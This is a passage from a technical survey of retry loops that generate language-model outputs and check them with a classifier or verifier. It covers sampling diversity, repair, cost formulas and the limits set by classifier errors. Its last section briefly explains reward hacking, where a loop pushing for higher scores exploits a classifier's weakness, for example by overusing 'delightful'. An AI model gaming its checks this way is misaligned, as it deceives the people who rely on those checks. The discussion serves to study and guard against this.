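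#### Temperature

Raising the temperature makes candidates vary more, but may also make each one worse. A loop can instead spread candidates over several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* with four small Qwen3 models on five reasoning benchmarks, using known answers and tests as the verifier. Sampling at 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised coverage by an average of 7.3 points compared with drawing 1,024 samples at a single temperature.

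In most of that comparison, the mixed batch had about 12 times as many samples. A fairer test used one model on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature produced some new correct answers, but a check of the reasoning showed that they were guesses, so no more problems counted as solved. Spreading the samples over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, raising coverage by 6.67 percentage points.

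Some of these differences may be luck. On one problem, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the true success rate at 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, a run of 1,024 samples would still have no successes about 14 percent of the time. The benefit of mixing temperatures also appears only in large batches. With few samples, coverage was similar at every temperature, so a loop drawing four candidates would gain little.

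#### Prompts and models

Changing the prompt can make candidates differ more. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each of several short Python tasks, with hidden tests as the verifier. Adding varied problem-solving instructions raised coverage from 82.1 to 89.9 percent. Assigning the model different roles, such as "mentor", barely helped (82.6 percent), and adding irrelevant text didn't help (81.6 percent). In a further test, relevant ideas for solving the problem worked best, while adding suggestions about baking or repeating the question word for word was useless or harmful. For the film review, one prompt might ask for an opening about the camera work and another might ask to keep the original sentence order.

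The candidates can also come from different models, but models tend to share weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. Mixing the two models added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent. A second model helps when it does better on the tasks that the first still fails, and its average accuracy doesn't measure this.

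Candidates can also differ because the model sees its earlier ones. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models for a better translation of a text, kept every version, and had a trained scorer pick the best. With few candidates, the versions were more diverse than independent draws, but later ones became repetitive. With 30 candidates, human annotators found the chosen translations more fluent but less accurate than those chosen from independent draws, perhaps because the source text had less influence as the conversation grew. The method is also slower because the candidates can't be generated in parallel.

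### Learning from a failed batch

Selection can't help when every candidate is wrong. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) rank the first batch of candidates, then use the verifier's diagnosis to write new ones. Their verifier isn't an external classifier, because they prompt the generator itself to judge the candidates. For code, they also use public tests.

The model derives criteria from the problem before it receives any candidates. For each candidate, it judges each criterion as satisfied, violated or unknown from the evidence, and combines the judgements into a score. If the best score is at least 0.5 and few judgements are unknown, the method returns the winner. Otherwise it writes three more candidates. Two of them repair the two highest-scoring candidates, and the third solves the problem in a different way. The method drops duplicates and invalid outputs, including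 code that fails a public test, then judges the remaining candidates against the original winner.

The table compares this with LLM-as-a-Verifier, a method that only ranks the original batch. Each batch had five candidates for code (the first three benchmarks) and three for the other tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 31B, ranking only | Gemma 4 31B, with repair | Qwen3-32B, ranking only | Qwen3-32B, with repair |
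|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 87.58 | 88.91 | 78.58 | 79.53 |
| HumanEval+ | 95.73 | 95.12 | 84.76 | 85.37 |
| MBPP | 81.75 | 83.07 | 76.46 | 76.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.65 | 85.75 | 75.80 | 76.80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.30 | 80.30 | 53.03 | 57.07 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.67 | 76.67 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| AMC 2023 | 97.50 | 97.50 | 75.00 | 77.50 |
| MATH-500 | 98.40 | 98.80 | 89.20 | 88.60 |

The repair method did better in nine of the 16 settings, tied in four and did worse in three. Most gains were small, and the 2.5 points on AMC come from a single problem. Tomihari and Ichikawa don't claim statistical significance. The two methods also evaluate candidates differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs.

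The evidence from LiveCodeBench is clearer. All five of Gemma's candidates were wrong on 117 problems, and the method solved 18 of them (15.38 percent). All five of Qwen's were wrong on 215, and the method solved 7 (3.26 percent). Selecting among the original candidates could not have solved any of these problems. But with Gemma, the method also returned a wrong answer on 18 problems where the original batch contained a correct one, so its final accuracy equaled that of a perfect selector without repairs.

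Keeping the original winner among the candidates matters because repairs can make correct answers wrong. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained a model to fix wrong solutions and leave correct ones alone. With four candidates per problem, it fixed 5 answers and broke 26, and accuracy fell from 82.61 to 71.20 percent. The model had learned to solve each problem again instead of editing cautiously.

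#### Combining all the candidates

A model can also read the whole batch and write one new answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to do this with four of its own solutions to a mathematics problem. Half of the 368,000 training examples taught it to solve problems directly, and the other half to improve on a set of candidates. The prompt included a short summary of each solution, but not the long reasoning before it or any verdicts or feedback from a verifier.

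Across five mathematics benchmarks, the trained model averaged 73.6 percent with this method. Taking the most common of the four answers gave 70.5 percent, and the best of three external reward models, which score answers, gave 70.9 percent. Before training, combining the candidates did no better than taking the most common answer, and both averaged 39.4 percent.

The gain was largest when few candidates were correct. With one correct solution among four on AIME 2024, the model answered correctly 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.8 percent for a majority vote. When all four were wrong, it still gave a correct answer in 16 of 272 trials, or 5.9 percent. On the other benchmarks, this rate ranged from 3.4 to 9.0 percent.

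A retry loop is in that last situation whenever an accurate classifier rejects a whole batch. Selection methods score zero there by definition, so they are a weak baseline. A fifth independent attempt would also succeed sometimes, but the study doesn't report how often on these problems. Some of the 5.9 percent may therefore come from trying again.

### Stopping the whole batch early

A round normally lasts until its slowest candidate finishes, but under the first-accepted rule, a loop can cancel the remaining candidates as soon as one passes. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, check answers even earlier, before any candidate is complete.

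One system writes up to 64 solutions to a mathematics problem in parallel. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before reconsidering, and whenever one does, the system copies the solution so far and prompts the model to answer from the copy. A trained verifier estimates the probability that each answer so far is correct. When the estimate for an answer reaches a threshold, the system stops all the solutions and returns that answer. If none does, it returns the highest-scoring final answer.

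With 64 solutions and many checks on each, even if overestimates are rare, one is likely to occur and end the round with a wrong answer. The verifier therefore has to be well *calibrated*, so that answers it scores at 0.9 are correct about 90 percent of the time. Most trained verifiers score each candidate alone. The *multi-sequence verifier* reads the generator's internal representations of all the answers together, so it can use agreement between solutions as evidence. It is small enough to score 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, whereas a language model that compares them in writing takes about 130 seconds.

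On the MATH benchmark with 64 solutions, the system matched the best accuracy of verifiers that score candidates separately, and its latency was less than half of theirs. It also improved ordinary best-of-64 selection, reaching 58.7 percent on the AMC12 competition compared with 55.2 percent for the best alternative. It consistently beat separate scoring only with about 16 or more candidates.

Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their verifier needs access to the generator's internals, which many commercial models don't provide. Checking unfinished work also requires an answer that the model can produce partway through. A half-written film review has no final sentiment or reading level to check, so a loop for such texts would usually have to run until a complete draft passes.

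## Counting the cost in candidates, rounds and tokens

Drawing several candidates per round usually produces an accepted output in fewer rounds but generates more text. The amount of extra text depends mostly on the pass rate s.

Suppose that each candidate for a task passes independently with the same probability s, as is the case when resampling on a single task. Pass rates vary with task difficulty, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) calculates the chance of success for each task and then averages across tasks.

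If the loop draws N candidates, all of them fail with probability (1 − s)^N. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^N

This holds for both strategies when they have the same budget of N candidates, but they differ in how many candidates they generate before they stop.

### One at a time

A loop that works on one candidate at a time reaches attempt j only if the first j − 1 attempts all failed, which has probability (1 − s)^(j − 1). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of attempts:

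1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N − 1) = (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a loop that keeps its last candidate when the budget runs out. The choice of fallback doesn't affect the count. With no limit on attempts, the expression becomes 1/s.

If each candidate passes with probability s = 0.3 and the budget is 12 candidates, at least one passes 98.6 percent of the time. The loop generates one candidate per round, so it averages 3.29 candidates and 3.29 rounds, but 17 percent of runs need more than five attempts.

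The first formula can also set the limit on candidates. The loop needs at least ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − s) candidates to pass with probability q. A 95 percent chance of passing requires 9 candidates at s = 0.3 and 59 at s = 0.05.

### In groups

A round of n independent candidates produces at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Treating the whole round as a single attempt with that pass rate gives the expected number of rounds, out of at most R:

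(1 − (1 − s)^(nR)) / (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Multiplying the expected number of rounds by n gives the expected number of candidates. With s = 0.3 and up to three rounds of four candidates, the loop takes 1.30 rounds and generates 5.19 candidates on average. The table shows other ways to divide the same budget of 12 candidates, all of which produce a passing candidate 98.6 percent of the time.

| Candidates per round | Rounds allowed | Average rounds | Average candidates |
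|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.93 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.30 | 5.19 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.12 | 6.71 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.00 | 12.00 |

Small groups give the better tradeoff between rounds and candidates here. Going from one candidate per round to two cuts the number of rounds by 41 percent and increases total candidates by 18 percent. Going from six to twelve saves about a tenth of a round and adds more than five candidates.

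Batches generate extra candidates because a one-at-a-time loop would have stopped at the first one that passed. When most candidates fail, there are few extras. At s = 0.05, groups of four reduce the average from 9.19 rounds to 2.48 and generate only 8 percent more candidates. At s = 0.8, they more than triple the number of candidates, from 1.25 to 4.01, and save a quarter of a round. Batches therefore suit hard tasks, while a loop should draw one candidate at a time when the first draft is likely to pass.

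Drafting several candidates per round shortens the wait by less than it reduces the number of rounds, because each round lasts as long as its slowest draft. If a draft takes 10 seconds on average and the slowest of four takes 15, the loop at s = 0.3 needs about 33 seconds one at a time and about 20 in groups of four. Grouping saves less time, or none, on hardware that can't run four drafts at once.

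*LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 500 mathematics problems. Its loop retries individual steps of a solution, with up to 32 candidates per step, and a trained verifier scores each candidate. When a step needed a score of 0.5, generating candidates in groups of two brought the average below two generation passes per step. At a threshold of 0.99, which far fewer candidates meet, this required groups of eight. Larger groups further reduced the number of passes but used more tokens.

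### When the pass rate changes between rounds

Revision changes the prompt after each failure, so the pass rate can change too. Let h_t be the probability that the candidate in round t passes, given that all earlier ones failed. With one candidate per round, the chance of success within R rounds is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_R)

and the expected number of rounds is

1 + (1 − h₁) + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + …

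with R terms in the sum. If every h_t equals s, both reduce to the formulas for resampling.

On a single task, h_t rises when the drafts and feedback bring the model closer to a pass, and falls when the model runs out of useful changes or the feedback misleads it. The average h_t over many tasks can fall even if feedback helps on every task, because the easy tasks pass first, leaving the harder ones.

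The order of the pass rates affects the average number of drafts but not the final success rate. Suppose a loop has four rounds with pass rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It succeeds 78 percent of the time and writes 2.30 drafts on average. If the rates are instead 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, it succeeds equally often but writes 2.77 drafts on average. Resampling at a constant pass rate of 0.3 succeeds 76 percent of the time and averages 2.53 drafts. Feedback that works only in the fourth round can therefore raise the success rate but require more drafts than resampling.

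If a revision costs the same as a fresh draft, it is worth choosing whenever its pass rate is higher. The right comparison is with a fresh draft on the tasks that have already failed. If a revision costs r times as much, the bar is higher. Repeating fresh drafts until one passes costs 1/s on average, while repeating revisions with a constant pass rate h costs r/h, so revision is cheaper only if

h > r × s

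If a fresh draft passes the classifier 30 percent of the time (s = 0.3), a revision that uses 1.5 times as many tokens must pass more than 45 percent of the time to use fewer tokens per passing output.

Good feedback can more than make up for the extra tokens it uses. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared revision using feedback with independent sampling, stopping both at the first pass. Within five attempts, independent sampling solved at most about 14 percent of a set of domain-reasoning tasks, while the best model with feedback solved 50 percent. If all tasks were equally hard, the average pass rates per attempt would be about 3 and 13 percent, so an attempt with feedback could use four times as many tokens and still need fewer tokens per pass. But the feedback could draw on the correct answer or the grading criteria, which a sentiment or topic classifier can't supply.

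*An Empirical Study on Self-correcting Large Language Models for Data Science Code Generation* (Tang Quoc, Ha Minh and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates from which h_t can be calculated. GPT-4 wrote short data science programs, unit tests checked them, and the error messages went into the next prompt.

| Attempts allowed | Problems solved (%) | Pass rate of the last attempt, h_t (%) |
|---|---|---|
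| 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 37.1 |
| 3 | 60.6 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 38.7 |

Five independent drafts with an average pass rate of 14 percent would have solved at most 53 percent, so revision looks far better. But the first attempt is suspiciously weak, since Tang Quoc and colleagues cite 43.3 percent on the same benchmark for Codex-002, an older model. Much of the jump at the second attempt may therefore be recovery from a poor first draft. They also report that allowing more than five refinements made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 39 percent at the fifth attempt unless the rate fell sharply right afterwards.

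### Tokens

Candidates are a fair unit of cost when every prompt has the same length, as in resampling. Revision prompts are longer, and if they keep the whole history they grow every round. Let the original prompt have P tokens, and let each failed draft and its feedback add A tokens. Over R rounds, the model reads

- R × P tokens with resampling
- R × P + (R − 1) × A tokens if only the latest draft goes back in
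- R × P + A × R(R − 1)/2 tokens if every earlier draft goes back in

The input total with the full history grows with the square of the number of rounds. With P = 400 and A = 300, ten rounds take 4,000 input tokens with resampling, 6,700 with only the latest draft, and 17,500 with the full history.

Most runs stop long before the limit, so the average is much lower than the worst case. If each draft passes with probability 0.3 and the limit is 12 rounds, the full-history loop reads about 3,450 tokens on average, compared with 24,600 when it uses every round. Resampling would average 1,315. With no limit on rounds, the full-history loop reads A(1 − s)/s² more tokens on average than resampling, so halving a small pass rate roughly quadruples the difference.

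Zhao and colleagues prove the same quadratic growth for chains of dependent steps, in which each call reads either all earlier results or only the one it needs. They compared the two approaches using GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. Replaying the full history took 35,124 input tokens per chain, while passing only the needed result, with a check after each step, took 3,217. The model got every link right in 65 of 70 chains with full replay and in all 70 with the shorter prompts, although the added check may explain that difference.

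With *prefix caching*, the server stores its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins the same way, so a long history takes less computation. On Zhao and colleagues' development problems, full replay used 11 times as much input as the short prompts, but only about 3 times as much once their calculation allowed for caching. A revision loop benefits if it adds new drafts at the end of the prompt and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

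A loop that discards its history avoids the quadratic term. In Tang Quoc and colleagues' system, each new prompt contains the problem and the latest feedback. Raising the limit from one attempt to five increased prompt tokens from 2.54 million to 9.29 million, a factor of 3.7. Their success rates imply an average of 3.07 attempts per problem at the higher limit, so the extra attempts account for most of the increase, and prompt tokens per attempt grew by only about a fifth. Tang Quoc and colleagues instead attribute the increase mainly to the long error messages.

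### Classifier calls

Every check costs something as well. If one check costs c times as much as one generation, then each attempt costs 1 + c, and the average cost per task of a one-at-a-time loop is

(1 + c) × (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s

The cost of a check relative to a generation, c, is close to zero for a small trained classifier but can be large for a prompted language model. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check its own steps with a yes or a no, a check cost 0.874 times as much as a solving call. At that ratio, the 3.29 attempts in the running example, including their checks, cost as much as 6.16 generations.

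A loop that returns the first passing candidate can check each batch in order and stop at a pass, which saves checks even though the whole batch has already been generated. With batches of four, it generates 5.19 candidates on average but checks only 3.29. A loop that returns the highest-scoring candidate has to check every candidate.

Checks that use more compute also leave room for fewer candidates in a fixed budget. Iyengar divides the budget by the compute needed for one candidate and its checks, counting unit tests as zero and a call to a model judge as one generation. A budget of 12 generations then allows 12 tested candidates or 6 judged ones. At s = 0.3, the chance that at least one candidate passes falls from 98.6 percent with 12 candidates to 88.2 percent with 6.

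Some loops require a candidate to pass several checks, which lowers the pass rate s and increases the number of attempts. In a hypothetical loop, 30 percent of candidates are correct, and each check accepts 90 percent of correct candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones. One check gives a pass rate of 0.34 and an average of 2.9 attempts if attempts are unlimited. Two independent checks that must both accept give a pass rate of 0.25 and an average of 4 attempts. Running both checks every time takes an average of 8 calls per accepted candidate, while skipping the second after a rejection takes 5.4. Zhao and colleagues prove that this shortcut doesn't change the number of attempts.

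If a verifier can judge part of an output, the loop can redo only that part. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 16-step arithmetic chains in which GPT-6 Astra made an error in about 5 percent of steps. Checking only at the end meant redoing all 16 steps after any error, and took 2.08 full attempts on average. Checking every four steps took 1.21 attempts per segment. With a perfect program as the verifier and each check assumed to count as one model call, four-step segments had the lowest total number of calls of the lengths tested. When each check counted as 4 calls, the best length was 8 steps, and at 16 calls it was the whole chain. A sentiment classifier can rarely be used this way, because a review that is positive overall can contain a negative paragraph.

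### Cost per task and cost per success

*Cost per task* averages over all runs, including those that end with nothing accepted. *Cost per success* divides that average by the share of runs that succeed. For a one-at-a-time loop with independent candidates, the chance of success cancels out:

[(1 + c) × (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s] ÷ [1 − (1 − s)^N] = (1 + c) / s

The average compute per success doesn't depend on the attempt limit N. A lower limit reduces the compute per task only because the loop gives up on more tasks. At s = 0.05, and if checks use no compute (c = 0), a limit of 12 attempts uses an average of 9.19 candidates per task and succeeds 46 percent of the time, while a limit of 3 uses 2.85 and succeeds 14 percent of the time. Both use 20 candidates per success. An engineer who reports only the compute per task can therefore make a loop look more than three times as efficient just by lowering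 the limit. For groups of n, if the loop checks every candidate, the compute per success is n(1 + c) / (1 − (1 − s)^n), which also doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare models in dollars. It divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt is correct, so the result is infinite for a problem that the model never solves. This measure counts correct outputs, whereas the formulas above count accepted ones. Dividing the cost per accepted output by the precision of acceptance gives the cost per correct output.

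They also found that self-refinement and majority voting rarely gained enough accuracy to justify their cost with models from 2024 and early 2025. This is weak evidence about a loop with an external classifier, because majority voting generates all its samples even when the first is right, and neither method uses an outside check to decide when to stop.

### Sequential and batched sampling as a transport problem

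*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses both strategies using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest cost. The starting distribution gives the model's probability of producing each possible output, and the target distribution favours correct outputs. The paper counts *proposals*, which are candidates drawn from the model.

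They prove that a sequential loop that draws candidates until the verifier accepts one needs 1/s candidates on average, even if the verifier makes mistakes. Here s is the solve rate times the true accept rate, plus the share of wrong candidates times the false accept rate. The second term is included because accepting a wrong candidate also ends the loop.

They then limit how far the returned outputs may depart from the model's usual ones. The limit, β, applies to how many times more likely an output is to come from the loop than from the model alone, averaged over the outputs that the loop returns. At β = 1 the loop can't change the distribution at all. In general, the returned output can pass the check with probability at most

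m = s + √(s(1 − s)(β − 1))

or 1 if this is larger. To stay within the limit, the loop must sometimes return an output that failed the check. One of their methods does this only on the first draw. If the first candidate fails, the loop keeps it anyway with probability (1 − m)/(1 − s), and otherwise draws until something passes. The chance of continuing is m − s, and continuing takes 1/s further proposals on average, so the expected total is 1 + (m − s)/s = m/s. Their other method can keep a failed candidate on any draw, and they prove that it needs the same number.

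With s = 0.3 and β = 1.5, m is 0.62 and the loop needs 2.08 proposals on average, down from 3.33. It needs fewer because it returns a rejected output 38 percent of the time. Each passing output still takes 3.33 proposals on average (2.08 divided by 0.62).

In their batched version, the model draws N + 1 candidates at once, the verifier checks N of them, and the loop returns the unchecked one if none passes. This takes N + 1 proposals however easy the task is. Even with a perfect verifier, the result is wrong with probability (1 − p)^(N + 1), where p is the solve rate. For 12 candidates and p = 0.3, this is 1.4 percent. A sequential loop with the same verifier and no limit on attempts never returns a wrong answer and needs 3.33 proposals on average at this solve rate, but it has to draw them one after another. Drawing groups of candidates over several rounds falls between these two extremes.

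The limit on departing from the model's usual outputs also restricts batch size. With p = 0.3 and β = 1.5, best-of-N may use at most two candidates, because a batch of three would return correct outputs more often than the limit allows. Mukherjee and colleagues' batched form of rejection sampling stays within the limit at any batch size because it keeps some failed candidates by design. Most classifier loops set no such limit, so the plain 1/s applies to them.

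In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, sampling until the verifier accepted a candidate took about 6 candidates per answer with a perfect verifier and about 8 with an imperfect one. The imperfect verifier accepted a smaller share of candidates, and some of those it accepted were still wrong.

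## How errors of the classifier limit the result

The attempt counts above measure how long the classifier takes to accept an output, whether or not that output is correct. If it accepts a wrong one, the loop stops, so the remaining attempts can't correct the error.

### The precision ceiling

For a single task, let p be the solve rate, t the classifier's true accept rate and f its false accept rate. A candidate is correct and passes with probability

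a = t × p

and is wrong and passes with probability f × (1 − p), so the pass rate is

s = a + f × (1 − p)

A one-at-a-time loop returns a correct output on attempt j if the first j − 1 candidates fail the check, which has probability (1 − s)^(j − 1), and candidate j is correct and passes, which has probability a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N − 1) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

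The first factor, a/s, is the precision of acceptance, which doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of returning a correct output therefore never exceeds a/s, however large N is.

Drawing candidates in groups changes the number of attempts but not the ceiling a/s, because a randomly chosen accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as the first one accepted. This holds only if every candidate is a fresh draw from the same prompt. Revising earlier candidates can change p, t and f from round to round. Returning the highest-scoring candidate replaces a/s with the precision at the top of the score range.

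The table uses a classifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and shows how often the loop ends in each way.

| Solve rate | Attempts allowed | Correct output (%) | Wrong output (%) | Nothing accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 69.5 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.30 | 12 | 78.9 | 20.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.30 | no limit | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 86.0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 47.0 |
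| 0.05 | 12 | 26.9 | 56.8 | 16.4 |
| 0.05 | no limit | 32.1 | 67.9 | 0 |

The same classifier works much less well with the weaker model, whose solve rate is 0.05. Raising the limit from 5 attempts to 12 adds 10 percentage points of correct outputs and 21 percentage points of wrong ones.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, the ratio of the classifier's acceptance rate for correct candidates to its rate for wrong ones, which is 9 here. At p = 0.30 the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, but at p = 0.05 they rise from 1:19 to only 9:19. For 90 percent of accepted outputs to be correct, t/f would have to be 21 in the first case and 171 in the second.

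The ceiling has little effect when there are few attempts and the false accept rate is low. Iyengar, who derives the same formula for a planning method called SPLIT, also proves that false acceptances can lower the chance of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false accept rate. With five attempts and f = 0.01, that limit is 5 percentage points.

### Moving the threshold

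A stricter threshold lowers both the rate at which the classifier accepts good outputs (t) and the rate at which it accepts bad ones (f). Precision rises only if f falls by a larger factor than t. The loop also needs more attempts, because the classifier accepts fewer outputs.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse this trade-off with the ROC curve, which plots t against f as the threshold changes. They prove that, for a given task, the accuracy of resampling depends only on the solve rate and this curve. The next table shows three points on a hypothetical curve, assuming no limit on attempts.

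| Threshold | t | f | Precision at p = 0.30 (%) | Average attempts | Precision at p = 0.05 (%) | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58.3 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79.4 | 2.9 | 32.1 | 7.1 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.02 | 92.8 | 5.2 | 61.2 | 20.4 |

The strict threshold returns a correct output more often only if the budget allows enough attempts to make up for the extra rejections. At p = 0.30 with five attempts, it returns a correct output 61 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the middle threshold. With 12 attempts, the strict threshold does better, at 86 percent compared with 79 percent. This comparison treats an empty result as no better than a wrong one. If a wrong output does more harm than none, the strict threshold may be preferable even with five attempts, since it returns a wrong output 5 percent of the time instead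 of 18 percent.

Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, with a language model scoring the patches. When the system wrote only one patch per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the system had no other patch to use when the check rejected a correct one. SPLIT selected no check for one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

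A wrong rejection does more damage when the loop revises outputs than when it resamples them. Resampling only wastes an attempt, but revising prompts the model to change an output that was already right, as can happen when model judges reject correct plans.

The classifier's behaviour among its highest-scoring outputs determines how far a very strict threshold can raise precision, and results at a lenient threshold don't reveal that behaviour. Dorner and colleagues show two verifiers that gave the same accuracy on a school mathematics problem with few samples per answer, but very different accuracy with many. An engineer therefore can't tell from a trial with few samples whether a larger budget will be worthwhile, and needs labelled examples from the top of the score range.

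Dorner and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, drawing one candidate at a time until one clears a threshold beats best-of-N at the same average number of candidates, though both approach the same limit. Best-of-N sometimes ends with only low-scoring candidates, and at other times keeps drawing after finding a very good one. This result is compatible with Iyengar's finding that choosing the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold, because Iyengar gave both methods the same maximum number of patches, whereas Dorner and colleagues count the average number drawn and can set the threshold separately for each task.

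### Weak and strong models under the same tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, appear to have been the first to state this limit for language models. At the time, many people hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by drawing enough samples. They tested this idea on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, using the original unit tests as the verifier. They then used larger hidden test suites to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

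Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For many of them, this share was so large that unlimited retries could not match a single program from GPT-4o. The shortfall came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 percent of the programs that passed were correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned them into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

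Each correct program then earned a reward of 1, and each wrong program that was accepted incurred a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even with free computation. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. The best limit varied widely between models, and for Code Llama it was much higher when the penalty was small.

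Accepted programs became less likely to be correct with each attempt, because the easy tasks pass early and wrong programs are more common on the hard ones that remain. In a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance, 58 percent of tasks are easy and 42 percent are hard. Llama solves the easy tasks 87 percent of the time and the hard ones 13 percent of the time. On every attempt, the tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 84 percent are correct, falling to 58 percent on the second and 42 percent on the third.

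Iyengar tested 17 models on HumanEval and found what looks like the opposite. The tests accepted 1.5 percent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, and across the models this rate rose almost in step with ability. Iyengar calls this a replication, but mainly compares the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas Stroebl and colleagues mainly compare the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

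A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so more of them get past the tests, but it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose that correct programs always pass, and that the weak model solves 10 percent of tasks and the strong model 90 percent. With Iyengar's rates for how often wrong programs pass (f), 88 percent of the weak model's accepted programs and 97 percent of the strong model's would be correct. The strong model still has the higher ceiling, but its advantage is smaller than a calculation with the same f for both models suggests.

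For classifiers that give a score, Iyengar attributes the effect to the threshold. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers, both right and wrong, had scored higher. An engineer who changes the generator should therefore reset the threshold, which isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests.

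### When more judges lower precision

Taking the majority vote of several checks reduces errors if their mistakes are independent, but language model judges often make the same mistakes.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for when it backfires. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false accept rates of one judge call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. Since the ceiling depends on the ratio of false to true accept rates, k calls lower it if and only if

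Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Extra votes hurt when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. A majority vote over many classifier calls nearly always gives the same verdict as most single calls, so if 75 percent of calls accept an answer, a large panel will nearly always accept it, even if it is wrong.

In Iyengar's example, 40 percent of answers are correct. Judges always accept 90 percent of these and always reject the rest, so adding votes leaves T at 0.9. Three calls in four accept each of 60 percent of the wrong answers, and one call in twenty accepts each of the others, so a single call accepts 47 percent of wrong answers on average. A very large panel accepts 60 percent of them, which lowers the ceiling from 56 to 50 percent. If 60 percent of calls instead accepted each correct answer, the panel would raise T from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling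 from 46 to 53 percent, even though it would still accept more wrong answers than a single judge.

With real judges, extra calls helped on one benchmark but not on another. On MATH-500, a third of wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2 percent and of correct answers by 2.6 percent, and it lowered the ceiling for 61 percent of problems. Final success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the extra calls mostly wasted money. On the science questions of GPQA, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. Only a trial on labelled answers can show whether extra calls will help.

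### Fitting the output to the classifier

The ceiling formula treats f as fixed, which is reasonable for resampling with an accept-or-reject rule because the loop keeps drawing from the same distribution. But choosing the highest score, or revising towards a higher one, favours whatever raises the score, including the classifier's mistakes. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, a sentiment classifier that gives too much weight to the word "delightful" might accept "two delightful hours of a story that drags", and a loop that keeps pushing for a higher score may well produce such a sentence, even without any information about the weakness.

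#### Choosing from a large batch

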